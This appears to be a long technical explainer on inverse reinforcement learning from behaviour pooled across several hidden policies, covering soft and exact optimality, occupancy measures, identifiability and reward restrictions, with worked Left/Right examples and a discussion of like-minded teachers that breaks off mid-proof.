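# Can one reward function explain behaviour pooled from several hidden policies, and what follows for inferring an AI system's goals?

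## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour when several policies may have produced it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. An observer records behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible for an agent trying to maximise its total reward. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. Engineers use IRL to train robots from human demonstrations and to predict drivers' routes, and economists use a closely related method to study how people make choices over time. In its basic form, IRL assumes that one agent with one objective produced all of the behaviour.

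A small example shows what can happen when that assumption is false. An agent has two actions, Left and Right, and both return it to the same state. Before each episode, a hidden coin toss selects one of two policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state. Policy A picks Left with probability 0.8, and Policy B picks it with probability 0.2. The agent follows the selected policy until the episode ends.

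An observer who doesn't know about the coin and pools all the choices finds Left half the time, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The reward function that best fits an even split values Left and Right equally, so the observer wrongly concludes that the agent is indifferent. In a ten-step episode, A goes Left eight times on average and B goes Left twice, whereas an indifferent agent would average five.

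People attribute goals to AI systems from pools of this kind. A language model's choices depend on its context, which is everything in its input that can change how it acts, including instructions, the task and earlier conversation. Researchers put many choices to a model and sometimes fit a single utility function to all the answers. If the model takes the safe option under some instructions and the risky one under others, the pooled answers could look like those of a model with no preference between safe and risky options, and a developer relying on the fitted goal would be wrong about the model under both kinds of instructions. Language models differ from coin-tossing agents in several ways, but the coin-tossing agent is easier to analyse, and most of the relevant mathematics concerns it.

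### The decision model

IRL usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory is the ordered record of states and actions in one episode.

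The value function of a policy gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each starting state:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The long-term value of an action can differ a good deal from its immediate reward. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) give the example of a taxi driver who may do better to refuse a well-paid trip if it ends where passengers are hard to find. An observer who sees the refusal has to decide how much of it reflects the fare and how much reflects the destination, which is a large part of what makes IRL difficult.

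A policy's occupancy measure is the expected discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. In the Left/Right example with γ = 0.9, the discounts 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10 over an endless episode, so A has an occupancy of 8 on Left and 2 on Right, and B has the reverse. The measure is useful because a policy's value is the sum of occupancy times reward over all the pairs. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives this form alongside the usual one. Averaging the occupancies of A and B gives 5 and 5, which is the blend that misled the observer.

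### Exact and soft optimality

To get from behaviour to reward, the observer needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its reward. The older assumption is exact optimality: the policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Its value then satisfies Bellman's equation,

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Usually one action in each state has the highest Q, and an exactly optimal agent always takes it, but few real data sets show such consistent choices. In the Left/Right example, a policy that uses both actions can be exactly optimal only if they have the same value. An observer who assumed exact optimality would therefore have to infer indifference between Left and Right from A, from B and from the pooled behaviour.

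Soft optimality allows for mistakes and variety. The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, λH, at each step. H is the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and λ is the temperature. With the bonus included in the future values, the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), summing over all actions b.

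Better actions are more likely to be chosen, but every action has some probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that raising the temperature λ makes the action probabilities more equal, while lowering it towards zero brings behaviour closer to exact optimality.

In the Left/Right example both actions lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter and the observer can turn the formula round:

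r(Left) − r(Right) = λ log( π(Left) / π(Right) ).

For A the difference is λ log 4, or about 1.39λ. For B it is −1.39λ, and for the pooled frequencies it is zero. The calculation gives the reward difference only as a multiple of the temperature λ, so an agent with a reward difference of 1.39 and a temperature of 1 behaves exactly like an agent with a difference of 2.77 and a temperature of 2.

Two agents can therefore share a reward and still act differently. Zhu and colleagues imagine two migrating birds that both score flying south at 0.8 and staying put at 0.2, but one picks the lower-scoring action more often. A third bird has the scores reversed. These numbers are scores for the actions, whereas the 0.8 and 0.2 of policies A and B are probabilities of taking them. Pooling the behaviour of all three birds would mix a difference in goals with a difference in consistency.

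Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the agent prefers randomness. In their account, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares with the machine-learning one, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a small shock that only the agent sees. If the shocks follow a certain extreme-value distribution and are drawn anew at every step, the agent's choices look to an observer exactly like soft-optimal ones. Apparent noise may therefore reflect information that the observer lacks. The observer also doesn't know which hidden policy is acting, but that policy stays the same for a whole episode, so watching more steps can help identify it.

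### What IRL takes in and returns

An IRL method takes the environment without its reward (the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor), together with either the agent's full policy or a set of trajectories. Soft-optimal versions often also assume the temperature is known. The method returns a reward function that best explains the behaviour.

Cao and colleagues trace inverse reinforcement learning to a question Rudolf Kalman raised in control theory in 1964, whether an observer of optimal control could recover the costs behind it, and to work in economics in the 1970s. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem for machine learning, partly to model humans and animals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three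 algorithms, two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for an observer who has only a finite set of trajectories. They also found that many rewards make the same policy optimal, which remains a difficulty for the field. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

Copying a policy is easier than inferring a reward, but the usual reason for inferring one is that it transfers better to new environments. Arora and Doshi explain that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, whereas an agent can use the same reward to make a new plan. A reward fitted to pooled data can serve this purpose quite well. Rawat and Rust describe a project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The function did not need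 to match any particular traveller's preferences, but inferring an AI system's goal does require the fitted reward to correspond to something in the system.

### Mixtures and identifiability

The coin-tossing agent is an instance of a finite mixture of policies. Such a process draws one of several policies, the components, with fixed probabilities, the mixing weights, and follows it for a whole episode. If policy k has weight wₖ and would produce trajectory τ with probability Pₖ(τ), then the mixture produces τ with probability

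P(τ) = w₁P₁(τ) + w₂P₂(τ) + … + w_K P_K(τ).

An observer computes the pooled policy by adding up the counts from all episodes and finding the frequency of each action in each state. In each state, the result is an average of the component policies weighted by how often each one visits that state, so it is a plain average when there is only one state and all episodes are the same length. If A reached some state four times as often as B, with the coin still fair, the pooled frequency of Left in that state would be (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68.

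Something is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling such as swapping the names A and B. This definition assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample cannot fix a failure of identifiability. For instance, the overall frequency of Left does not identify the mixture. A frequency of 0.5 could also come from two equally weighted policies that choose Left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, from a policy at 0.8 with weight one quarter and another at 0.4 with weight three quarters, or from a single policy that really is indifferent.

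### Two inverse problems

Getting from data to a goal takes two separate inferences. One recovers the component policies from the data, which is a mixture problem, and the other recovers a reward from a policy, which is IRL in the narrow sense.

To estimate a single agent's policy, Cao and colleagues divide the number of times the agent took action a in state s by the number of times it was in s. This ratio converges to the agent's policy as the record grows, so they can treat the policy as known and study how to infer the reward from it. When several policies produced the record, the ratio still converges, but to the pooled policy.

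Recovering the reward remains ambiguous even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly. Counting unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state, and they correspond to what the literature calls potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and replace the reward by

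r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

With shaping, the agent gains a discounted Φ when it enters a state and loses Φ when it leaves. Over an endless trajectory, these gains and losses cancel except for the loss at the start, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. In the Left/Right example, shaping adds the same constant to both rewards.

Shaping is harmless until the observer applies the inferred reward in a different environment, because, as Rawat and Rust note, two rewards that imply the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume exact optimality and distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Some ambiguity is only a matter of representation, since multiplying every reward by a positive number or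 adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment. They call the rest experimental. It remains when the behaviour seen so far fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

Zhu and colleagues treat ambiguity about the mixture as additional to ambiguity about the reward, and the two need separate remedies. Better reward inference does not help an observer who starts from the pooled policy, because that observer has already made the mistake of assuming that one policy produced the data. Given an even split between Left and Right, a flawless method will return equal rewards, which is the right answer for the pooled policy. Some reward will fit almost any pooled policy, so a good fit will not reveal the mistake either.

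### Three kinds of data

How much an observer can recover depends on what the records preserve. Pooled counts preserve the least, because they record only how often each action occurred in each state across all episodes. They are enough to compute the pooled policy and a reward that matches it. Zhu and colleagues do this in their method for separating hidden groups, but only as one starting point for a search that returns to the individual trajectories.

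Whole trajectories also preserve which choices occurred in the same episode. In the Left/Right example, a ten-step episode with eight Lefts is 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely under A as under B, so an observer who already knew the two policies could confidently assign most episodes of that length to the right one. An observer who doesn't know the policies has to infer them and, at the same time, which one produced each episode. Trajectories therefore help mainly with recovering the policies.

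Observing behaviour in several environments mainly helps to recover the reward. The observer keeps the same agent but changes the transition probabilities or the discount factor, as a psychologist might rearrange a maze for the same mouse (an example from Amin and Singh). Cao and colleagues prove that for a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature, two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided they differ enough that only a constant shaping term would leave behaviour unchanged in both. Their proof assumes that the agent has the same reward in each environment. For a mixture, the observer must also match each policy in one environment to the same agent's policy in the other. Swapping the names A and B in only one environment would no longer be harmless, because it would combine the behaviour of two different agents and attribute a single reward to the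 pair.

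## Can one reward always reproduce the pooled behaviour?

One reward can always reproduce the pooled behaviour if the observer assumes soft optimality, the reward can take any value for each state and action, and the pooled policy gives every action some probability. To show this, one can first replace the mixture with a single policy that visits each state-action pair as often as the mixture does, then build a reward that makes that policy soft-optimal. Under exact optimality, often no single reward fits unless the observer counts a constant reward as a fit. Restrictions on the form of the reward can also rule out a fit.

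### One policy with the same occupancy

A mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of its components' occupancies. Write μₖ(s) for the discounted frequency with which policy k visits state s. The mixture takes action a in state s with discounted frequency Σ wₖ μₖ(s) πₖ(a | s), and dividing this by the mixture's visits to s gives the action probabilities of a single policy:

π̄(a | s) = Σ wₖ μₖ(s) πₖ(a | s) / Σ wₖ μₖ(s), summing over the components k.

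Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that a policy built this way has the same occupancy measure as the process it replaces. The policy is also simpler, because its choices depend only on the current state. In a mixture, the agent's earlier choices in the episode help predict what it will do next, because they are evidence of which component is acting.

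The proof is mostly bookkeeping. An agent's discounted visits to a state must equal its chance of starting there, p₀, plus the discounted visits that flow in from elsewhere:

μ(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ μ(s) π̄(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summing over all s and a.

The mixture's occupancy satisfies this equation because π̄ is the ratio of the mixture's occupancies. The occupancy of an agent that follows π̄ also satisfies it. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two occupancies are the same. The theorem also covers infinite state and action spaces, and components that have memory within an episode.

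Averaging the components' action probabilities without the weights μₖ(s) would not work. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) uses the weighted construction to turn a series of policies into one because a policy's value is linear in its occupancies but generally not in its action probabilities. The formula does not specify what to do in states that no component ever visits. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that the single policy can take any action in those states without changing the occupancy.

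Mixtures like this are common in real data. Laroche and colleagues give the example of medical records, in which doctors with different habits treat the patients. Another example is the log of an agent that is still learning. If the agent updates its policy after every episode, a log of N episodes has the same expected occupancy as a process that draws one of the N successive policies at random before each episode, so a single policy can match that occupancy too.

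The first of two qualifications concerns discounting. The formula weights a visit at step t by γᵗ, but the previous section defined the pooled policy using raw counts. Suppose there is only one state, where Left ends the episode and Right returns to the same state. B then stays much longer than A and supplies most of the data. The pooled frequency of Left is 0.32 in the raw counts, but the policy that matches the discounted occupancy picks Left with probability 0.35 when γ is 0.9, and 0.44 when γ is 0.5. Laroche and colleagues point out that using raw counts instead of discounted ones introduces a bias when the underlying behaviour has memory. The difference disappears if the agent can reach each state at only one point in the episode, or if there is no discounting.

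The other qualification is that only average frequencies have to match. In an example from the same paper, an agent repeats one action n times and then takes a different action that ends the episode, so all its episodes have the same length. The single policy with the same occupancy stops at random, so its episodes vary in length.

### A reward for any policy

The second step no longer involves the mixture. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and for any function v that assigns a number to each state, π is the soft-optimal policy for the reward

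f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that action a may lead to. They also prove that no other rewards have π as their soft-optimal policy.

The formula works if v is the value function for this reward, because the long-term value of an action is then Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Dividing by λ and taking exponentials gives π(a | s) times a factor that is the same for every action. That factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1, leaving π.

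The rest of the proof shows that v is in fact the value function. Let V be the true optimal value under f, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ be the error. Substituting f into the soft version of Bellman's equation gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ E[g(s′)]), summing over the actions a.

At the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side averages terms that are all at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ is less than 1, min g cannot be negative. The same reasoning at the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. The error is therefore zero everywhere.

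The value v(s) can be chosen freely in each state, which gives the n free numbers counted in the previous section, and v is the negative of the shaping potential Φ. Cao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a random environment of ten states and five actions. They gave an optimiser the exact policy and ran it from six random starting points. The learned reward reproduced the original policy with errors of the order of 10⁻⁴, but it did not match the true reward.

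Economists had reached essentially the same result two decades earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and explains that they choose one reward from the family by setting the reward of one action in each state to zero. In a well-known model of bus engine replacement, that action is replacing the engine. Kang stresses that this is a normalisation and does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. For continuous states and actions, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same ambiguity and shows that the reward can also be changed wherever the agent goes with probability zero.

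If v is set to zero everywhere, the reward becomes f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), which is the policy on a logarithmic scale. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) call the logarithm of the observed policy a pseudo-reward. They show that if the agent is soft-optimal for some unknown reward, the pseudo-reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies in the same environment, so an observer can compare policies without knowing the true reward. But the same formula also fits action frequencies that no single agent's goal produced, so a good fit does not show whether the behaviour came from a mixture of policies.

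Every action must have a positive probability because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Soft-optimal components always meet this condition, and so do mixtures of them. If no component ever takes some action in a state, no finite reward reproduces the pooled policy exactly, but a reward with a large enough penalty on that action comes as close as the observer likes.

### A preference that changes between states

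Adding a second state to the Left/Right example shows what kind of reward this procedure produces. The agent starts in s1, where Left ends the episode and Right leads to s2. In s2, either action ends the episode. As before, a fair coin chooses between policies A and B. In both states, A picks Left with probability 0.8 and B picks it with probability 0.2.

In s1 the pooled chance of Left is 0.5, as before. But A reaches s2 in only 20 percent of its episodes, while B reaches it in 80 percent, so the pooled chance of Left in s2 is

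(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.32.

Discounting makes no difference here, because the agent can be in s2 only on the second step. With a temperature of 1 and v = 0, the fitted rewards are as follows.

| Policy | Left in s1 | Right in s1 | Left in s2 | Right in s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| B alone | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Pooled | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.14 | −0.39 |

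According to the pooled reward, the agent is indifferent in s1 and prefers Right by 0.75 in s2. This difference arises because the mix of policies in the data changes, with four out of five episodes that reach s2 coming from B. Neither policy itself changes between the two states, but an observer might wrongly conclude that something about s2 makes Right more attractive.

Another choice of v removes the change of preference but introduces a different error. With no discounting, a reward of −1.89 for Left and −1.14 for Right in both states fits the pooled policy equally well. Under this reward, the agent always prefers Right by 0.75. But every action has a negative reward, so ending the episode is an advantage, and in s1 the advantage of ending it with Left exactly offsets the higher reward for Right. This is wrong about A, which prefers Left, and understates B's preference for Right.

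In this small environment, the pooled policy matches the mixture's whole trajectories as well as its averages, because each state can be reached by only one sequence of actions. Both the mixture and the pooled policy produce Left in 50 percent of episodes, Right then Left in 16 percent, and Right twice in 34 percent. A plain average of A and B would pick Left half the time in s2, and so produce Right then Left in 25 percent of episodes.

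### Exact optimality

The result is quite different if the observer assumes that the agent achieves the highest possible return. Because a policy's return J is linear in its occupancy, a mixture's return is the weighted average of its components' returns, a fact that *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) uses for policies drawn at random at the start. Let J* be the highest return that any policy can achieve under a given reward. Then

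J* − J(mixture) = w₁(J* − J₁) + w₂(J* − J₂) + … + w_K(J* − J_K).

No term on the right can be negative, because every weight is positive and no policy does better than J*. The left side is therefore zero only if every term is zero, so a reward makes the mixture optimal if and only if it makes every component optimal. The set of rewards that fit the mixture is the intersection of the sets that fit its components.

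Suppose there is one state and two policies, one that always goes Left and one that always goes Right. The first is optimal when r(Left) ≥ r(Right) and the second when r(Right) ≥ r(Left), so both are optimal only when the reward is constant, with r(Left) = r(Right). This is true for any mix of the two, even if 99 percent of episodes go Left. An observer who assumed soft-optimal behaviour would instead infer a strong preference for Left from that 99 to 1 split, with a reward difference of λ log 99, or about 4.6λ.

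The intersection can contain non-constant rewards if the component policies have something in common. Suppose neither policy ever takes a third action, Wait. The rewards that fit both policies are then those with r(Left) = r(Right) ≥ r(Wait). The observer learns nothing about the choice between Left and Right, where the policies differ, but can still infer that neither policy would gain by waiting.

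If the pooled policy takes every action in every state, a reward makes it optimal only if all actions in a state have the same long-term value V(s), so that r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]. This is the formula from Cao and colleagues without the logarithm. The rewards that satisfy it are the zero reward plus shaping, and they make all policies equally good. This applies to mixtures of A and B and, as the previous section noted, to A and B on their own.

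The same conclusion has a geometric form. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set, and those optimal for a given reward form a face of that set, like a side or corner of a polygon. A face that contains a blend of two points also contains both points. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, work out which face belongs to any given occupancy measure, for processes that eventually stop. When the policies being mixed are very different, the smallest face containing their blend may be the entire set. The blend is then optimal only for trivial rewards, under which every policy is equally good.

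Amin and Singh consider rewards that depend only on the state. Each observed policy imposes a linear inequality on the reward for every state and action, and the rewards that fit the policy satisfy all these inequalities and form a polytope (a many-sided solid). They intersect the polytopes from several environments to narrow down one agent's reward. The intersection always contains the zero reward, and it also contains the agent's own reward if the agent has one. If the polytopes come from several agents with different goals, the intersection may not contain any agent's own reward, because a reward that one agent pursues may not fit another's behaviour.

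An observer can relax the requirement by letting each policy fall short of the best return by some margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators to try to recover the true reward behind their behaviour. For the two rigid policies, with γ = 0.9 and a permitted shortfall of 1, the rewards for Left and Right could differ by up to 0.1 in either direction. The constant reward is still in the middle of the permitted range, so the margin does not help to identify either policy's goal.

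Exact optimality also doesn't show how an agent mixes policies. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves that an agent maximising its average reward per step can pick a different optimal policy every time it visits a state and still be optimal. A reward that makes all the component policies optimal therefore fits both an agent that keeps to one of them for a whole episode and one that switches constantly.

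### Restrictions on the reward

The guarantee under soft optimality requires a reward that can differ for every state and action. Many IRL methods restrict the reward. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists several common restrictions, including rewards that depend only on the state and rewards that stay the same over time.

The argument for state-only rewards is that they transfer better. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that a reward must depend only on the state if it is to keep its meaning under every possible change to the environment's dynamics. In its example, moving the reward from one action to another leaves the best policy unchanged, but once two actions swap destinations, the altered reward leads the agent to a bad state repeatedly. Unlike the economists' normalisation, restricting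 rewards to states leaves the model unable to represent some behaviour.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. If the reward ignores the action, an agent can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. A state-only reward therefore fits a policy if and only if some function v satisfies

λ log( π(a | s) / π(a₀ | s) ) = γ ( E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, a₀] )

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is any fixed reference action. With k actions and n states, that makes n × (k − 1) conditions on n unknowns, so with more than two actions there are more conditions than unknowns.

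In the one-state example, both actions lead to the same place, so the right-hand side is zero and a state-only reward can fit only an even split. The pooled policy is an even split, so a state-only reward fits it perfectly, but fits neither A nor B. In the two-state example, a state-only reward fails in s2, where both actions end the episode but the pooled policy picks Left only 32 percent of the time. When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for the function v, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible.

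Conversely, a restricted class can contain a reward for every component but none for the pool. One example is the class of rewards that depend only on the action. It contains rewards for A and B, whose rows in the table above are the same for s1 and s2, and it also contained one for the pooled policy, with −1.89 for Left and −1.14 for Right. The pooled policy no longer fits if the chain has a third state, s3, which the agent reaches by choosing Right in s2 and where either action ends the episode. A reaches s3 in 4 percent of its episodes and B in 64 percent, so the pooled probability of Left there is 0.24. With no discounting, the only reward in this class that fits the pooled policy in both s2 and s3 is −1.87 for Left and −0.69 for Right. Under that reward, the agent would choose Left in s1 with probability 0.39, but the pooled frequency is 0.5, so no reward in the class fits all three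 states.

The calculation is the same if s1, s2 and s3 are one state at three successive steps and the observer keeps track of the step. The restriction is then that the reward must not change over time. Cao and colleagues warn that, over a fixed number of steps, an arbitrary policy may not fit any reward that stays constant over time.

A single quadratic reward can also fail to reproduce pooled behaviour. In the setting that Cao and colleagues take from control theory, the action is a real number, the state responds to it linearly with Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic. The soft-optimal policy is then always a bell curve over actions. A mixture of two bell curves with different centres is not a bell curve, so no quadratic reward reproduces it, even if each component has a quadratic reward that fits it. If one driver tends to pass an obstacle a metre to the left and another a metre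 to the right, the closest single bell curve is centred on the obstacle.

Large problems usually need a reward that is a weighted sum of a few features, such as distance travelled or number of turns. A policy's return then depends only on its feature averages, meaning the expected total of each feature over an episode. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) shows that when the feature weights lie between −1 and 1, the largest difference in return that any such reward can create between two policies equals the sum of the absolute differences between their feature averages. Two policies with the same averages therefore get the same return from every such reward.

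van der Laan and colleagues describe soft-optimal IRL as finding the most random behaviour that meets certain constraints taken from the data. If the constraints are feature averages, the fitted policy has to reproduce those averages but may be wrong about everything else. Suppose the only feature in the two-state example is the number of times the agent goes Left. The mixture averages 0.66 Lefts per episode. With no discounting and a temperature of 1, the reward that matches this average gives Left −0.03 and Right 0, which is close to indifference. The policies compare as follows.

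| | Left in s1 | Left in s2 | Lefts per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled policy | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Policy fitted to one feature | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The fitted policy matches the average but not the behaviour in either state. It tends to go Right in s1 because doing so lengthens the episode and adds a second entropy bonus. A separate feature for Left in each state would restore the exact fit, but it would also bring back the apparent change of preference.

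An observer can also learn little from feature averages about how many policies produced the data. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that when there are d features, a mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies can reproduce the averages of any policy, provided episodes end reliably enough. With one feature, two policies are enough. If 66 percent of episodes follow a policy that always goes Left and 34 percent follow one that always goes Right, the average is again 0.66 Lefts per episode, and the observer would fit the same reward of −0.03 to these two policies as to A and B.

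## What does the fitted reward measure when the policies want different things?

When the pooled policies have different goals, the fitted reward describes an imaginary single agent that chooses each action as often as the pool does. This reward is generally neither one policy's reward nor the average of them all. How closely the imaginary agent resembles the real ones depends on how much they disagree and how often each appears in the data.

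### The log of an average

Suppose the coin in the Left/Right example is biased, so A acts in 75 percent of episodes and B in 25 percent. The pooled frequency of Left is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. At a temperature of 1, the fitted reward for Left exceeds the fitted reward for Right by log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. The true difference is +1.39 for A and −1.39 for B, and their weighted average is 0.69.

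The two numbers differ because the fit averages the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

fitted reward: log( w₁π₁(a) + w₂π₂(a) )

average reward: w₁ log π₁(a) + w₂ log π₂(a).

The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. Here it is larger by 0.14 for Left and by 0.21 for Right, which narrows the gap between the two actions from 0.69 to 0.62. An observer could also mistake the result for A's reward pursued at 2.2 times the temperature.

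With one state, the fitted difference always lies between the components' differences, because the pooled frequency lies between their frequencies. But it can have the opposite sign to their average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90 percent of people slightly prefer one response to another (a reward of 1 against 0.5) and the other 10 percent find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The majority picks that response with probability 0.62 and the minority almost never does, so the pooled frequency is 0.56 and the fitted difference is +0.24. The average difference is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.6. The strength of the minority's preference hardly affects the fit, because a probability can't fall below zero and a difference of −5 would have produced nearly the same choices as −10.5.

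Shirali and colleagues also approximate the size of the error. Disagreement shifts the pooled frequency by roughly half the curvature of the choice formula times the variance of the reward differences, so the error is small when the components nearly agree. For A and B at 75 to 25, the average difference of 0.69 alone would imply a frequency of 0.67. The approximation lowers this to 0.61, which overcorrects, since the true frequency is 0.65.

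An observer who has only the pooled frequency can't correct the error, since these three mixtures all give 0.65 but have different averages:

| Probability of Left in each component | Fitted difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (75%) and 0.2 (25%) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 (50%) and 0.31 (50%) | 0.62 | 1.90 |
| 0.722 (90%) and 0.00001 (10%) | 0.62 | −0.29 |

### Teachers who share a goal

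The pooled data are more useful if the agents want nearly the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies teachers whose rewards are noisy versions of one shared reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of d features. The shared weights are w*, and teacher i has weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ is drawn independently for each teacher. Each teacher follows a policy that is optimal for its own weights. The observer sees one trajectory from each teacher and wants a policy that does well under w*.

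Their approach is feature matching. The observer adds up the discounted features along each trajectory, averages the totals over all the teachers, and looks for a policy with the same expected totals. If μ(π) denotes the expected totals of policy π, its return under weights w is w · μ(π). A policy that matches the totals therefore matches the teachers' average return under w*, even though the observer doesn't know w*. Two established IRL methods, apprenticeship learning and maximum-entropy IRL, produce such policies.

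The guarantee can require a lot of data. With two features and γ = 0.9, Noothigattu and colleagues' formula requires about 53,000 teachers, each observed for 36 steps, to come within 1 unit of the teachers' average return with 95 percent confidence, when returns can range from about −14 to 14. They note that some applications have this much data, such as an earlier project that collected answers to ethical dilemmas from 1.3 million people.

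Matching the average teacher is worthwhile only if the average teacher is good. Let π* be the best policy under the shared reward and πᵢ the policy of teacher i. Since πᵢ is at least as good as π* under the teacher's own weights, any advantage that π* has under w* must come from the noise:

w* · μ(π*) − w* · μ(πᵢ) ≤ ηᵢ · ( μ(πᵢ) − μ(π*) ).

If every feature lies between −1 and 1, the difference in feature totals has length at most 2√d/(1 − γ). Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each feature typically has length σ√d. The average loss is therefore at most the product of the two, 2dσ/(1 − γ), which is of order dσ for a fixed discount factor.

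This bound is informative only if σ√d is below 1, meaning that a typical noise vector is shorter than the longest shared weight vector the model allows. Otherwise it is no tighter than 2√d/(1 − γ), which is already the most any policy can lose because the shared weights have length at most 1.

In the worst case, the loss does grow in proportion to dσ. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with one valuable action, worth dσ/2 under the shared reward, and many worthless actions that each combine a different set of irrelevant features. Noise makes a typical teacher put positive weight on about half of the irrelevant features. Some action combines exactly those features, and the teacher often prefers it to the valuable one. Adding more teachers doesn't help, because they make the same kind of mistake.

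In their simulations of a sailing task on a ten-by-ten grid, the teachers' average return under the shared reward dropped from 14.27 to 9.84 as σ rose from 0.5 to 1. In another task, an agent fetches milk from across a room and tries to soothe crying babies on the way without disturbing the quiet ones. There the return fell from 3.93 to 0.39. In both tasks, feature matching earned almost exactly the teachers' average return.

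Lemma 4.2 in the same paper is meant to show that a method that does more than match the average may still be unable to find the shared reward's best policy, even with unlimited data. Its argument is that two shared rewards with different best policies can produce the same distribution of teachers. The construction starts with one state, three actions and two features. Action a scores 0.5 on both features. Action b scores 1 on the first feature and −δ/2 on the second, and c scores the reverse. If the shared reward gives each feature the weight v, then a is best, with a reward of v against v(1 − δ/2) for the others. But teachers whose noise favours one feature choose b or c, in equal numbers. With a suitable v, there is a value of δ at which exactly a third of the teachers choose each action.

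The proof then adds two more features, on which b is the all-rounder and the other two actions are specialists. If the shared reward uses only these new features, b is the best action and, according to the proof, the teachers again split equally among the three actions. An observer who saw this split could not tell whether a or b was best.

The last step works only if each teacher's noise affects just the features that the shared reward uses. The lemma assumes noise on every feature, in which case teachers also respond to features that the shared reward ignores, and the two splits no longer match. In fact, if noise close to zero on all features has positive probability, as with Gaussian noise, two shared rewards with different unique best policies can't produce the same distribution. To see why, give the same noise to one teacher under shared weights w and another under w′, and let p and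 q be the policies they choose. Each policy is best for its own teacher, so adding the two optimality conditions gives

(w′ − w) · ( μ(q) − μ(p) ) ≥ 0.

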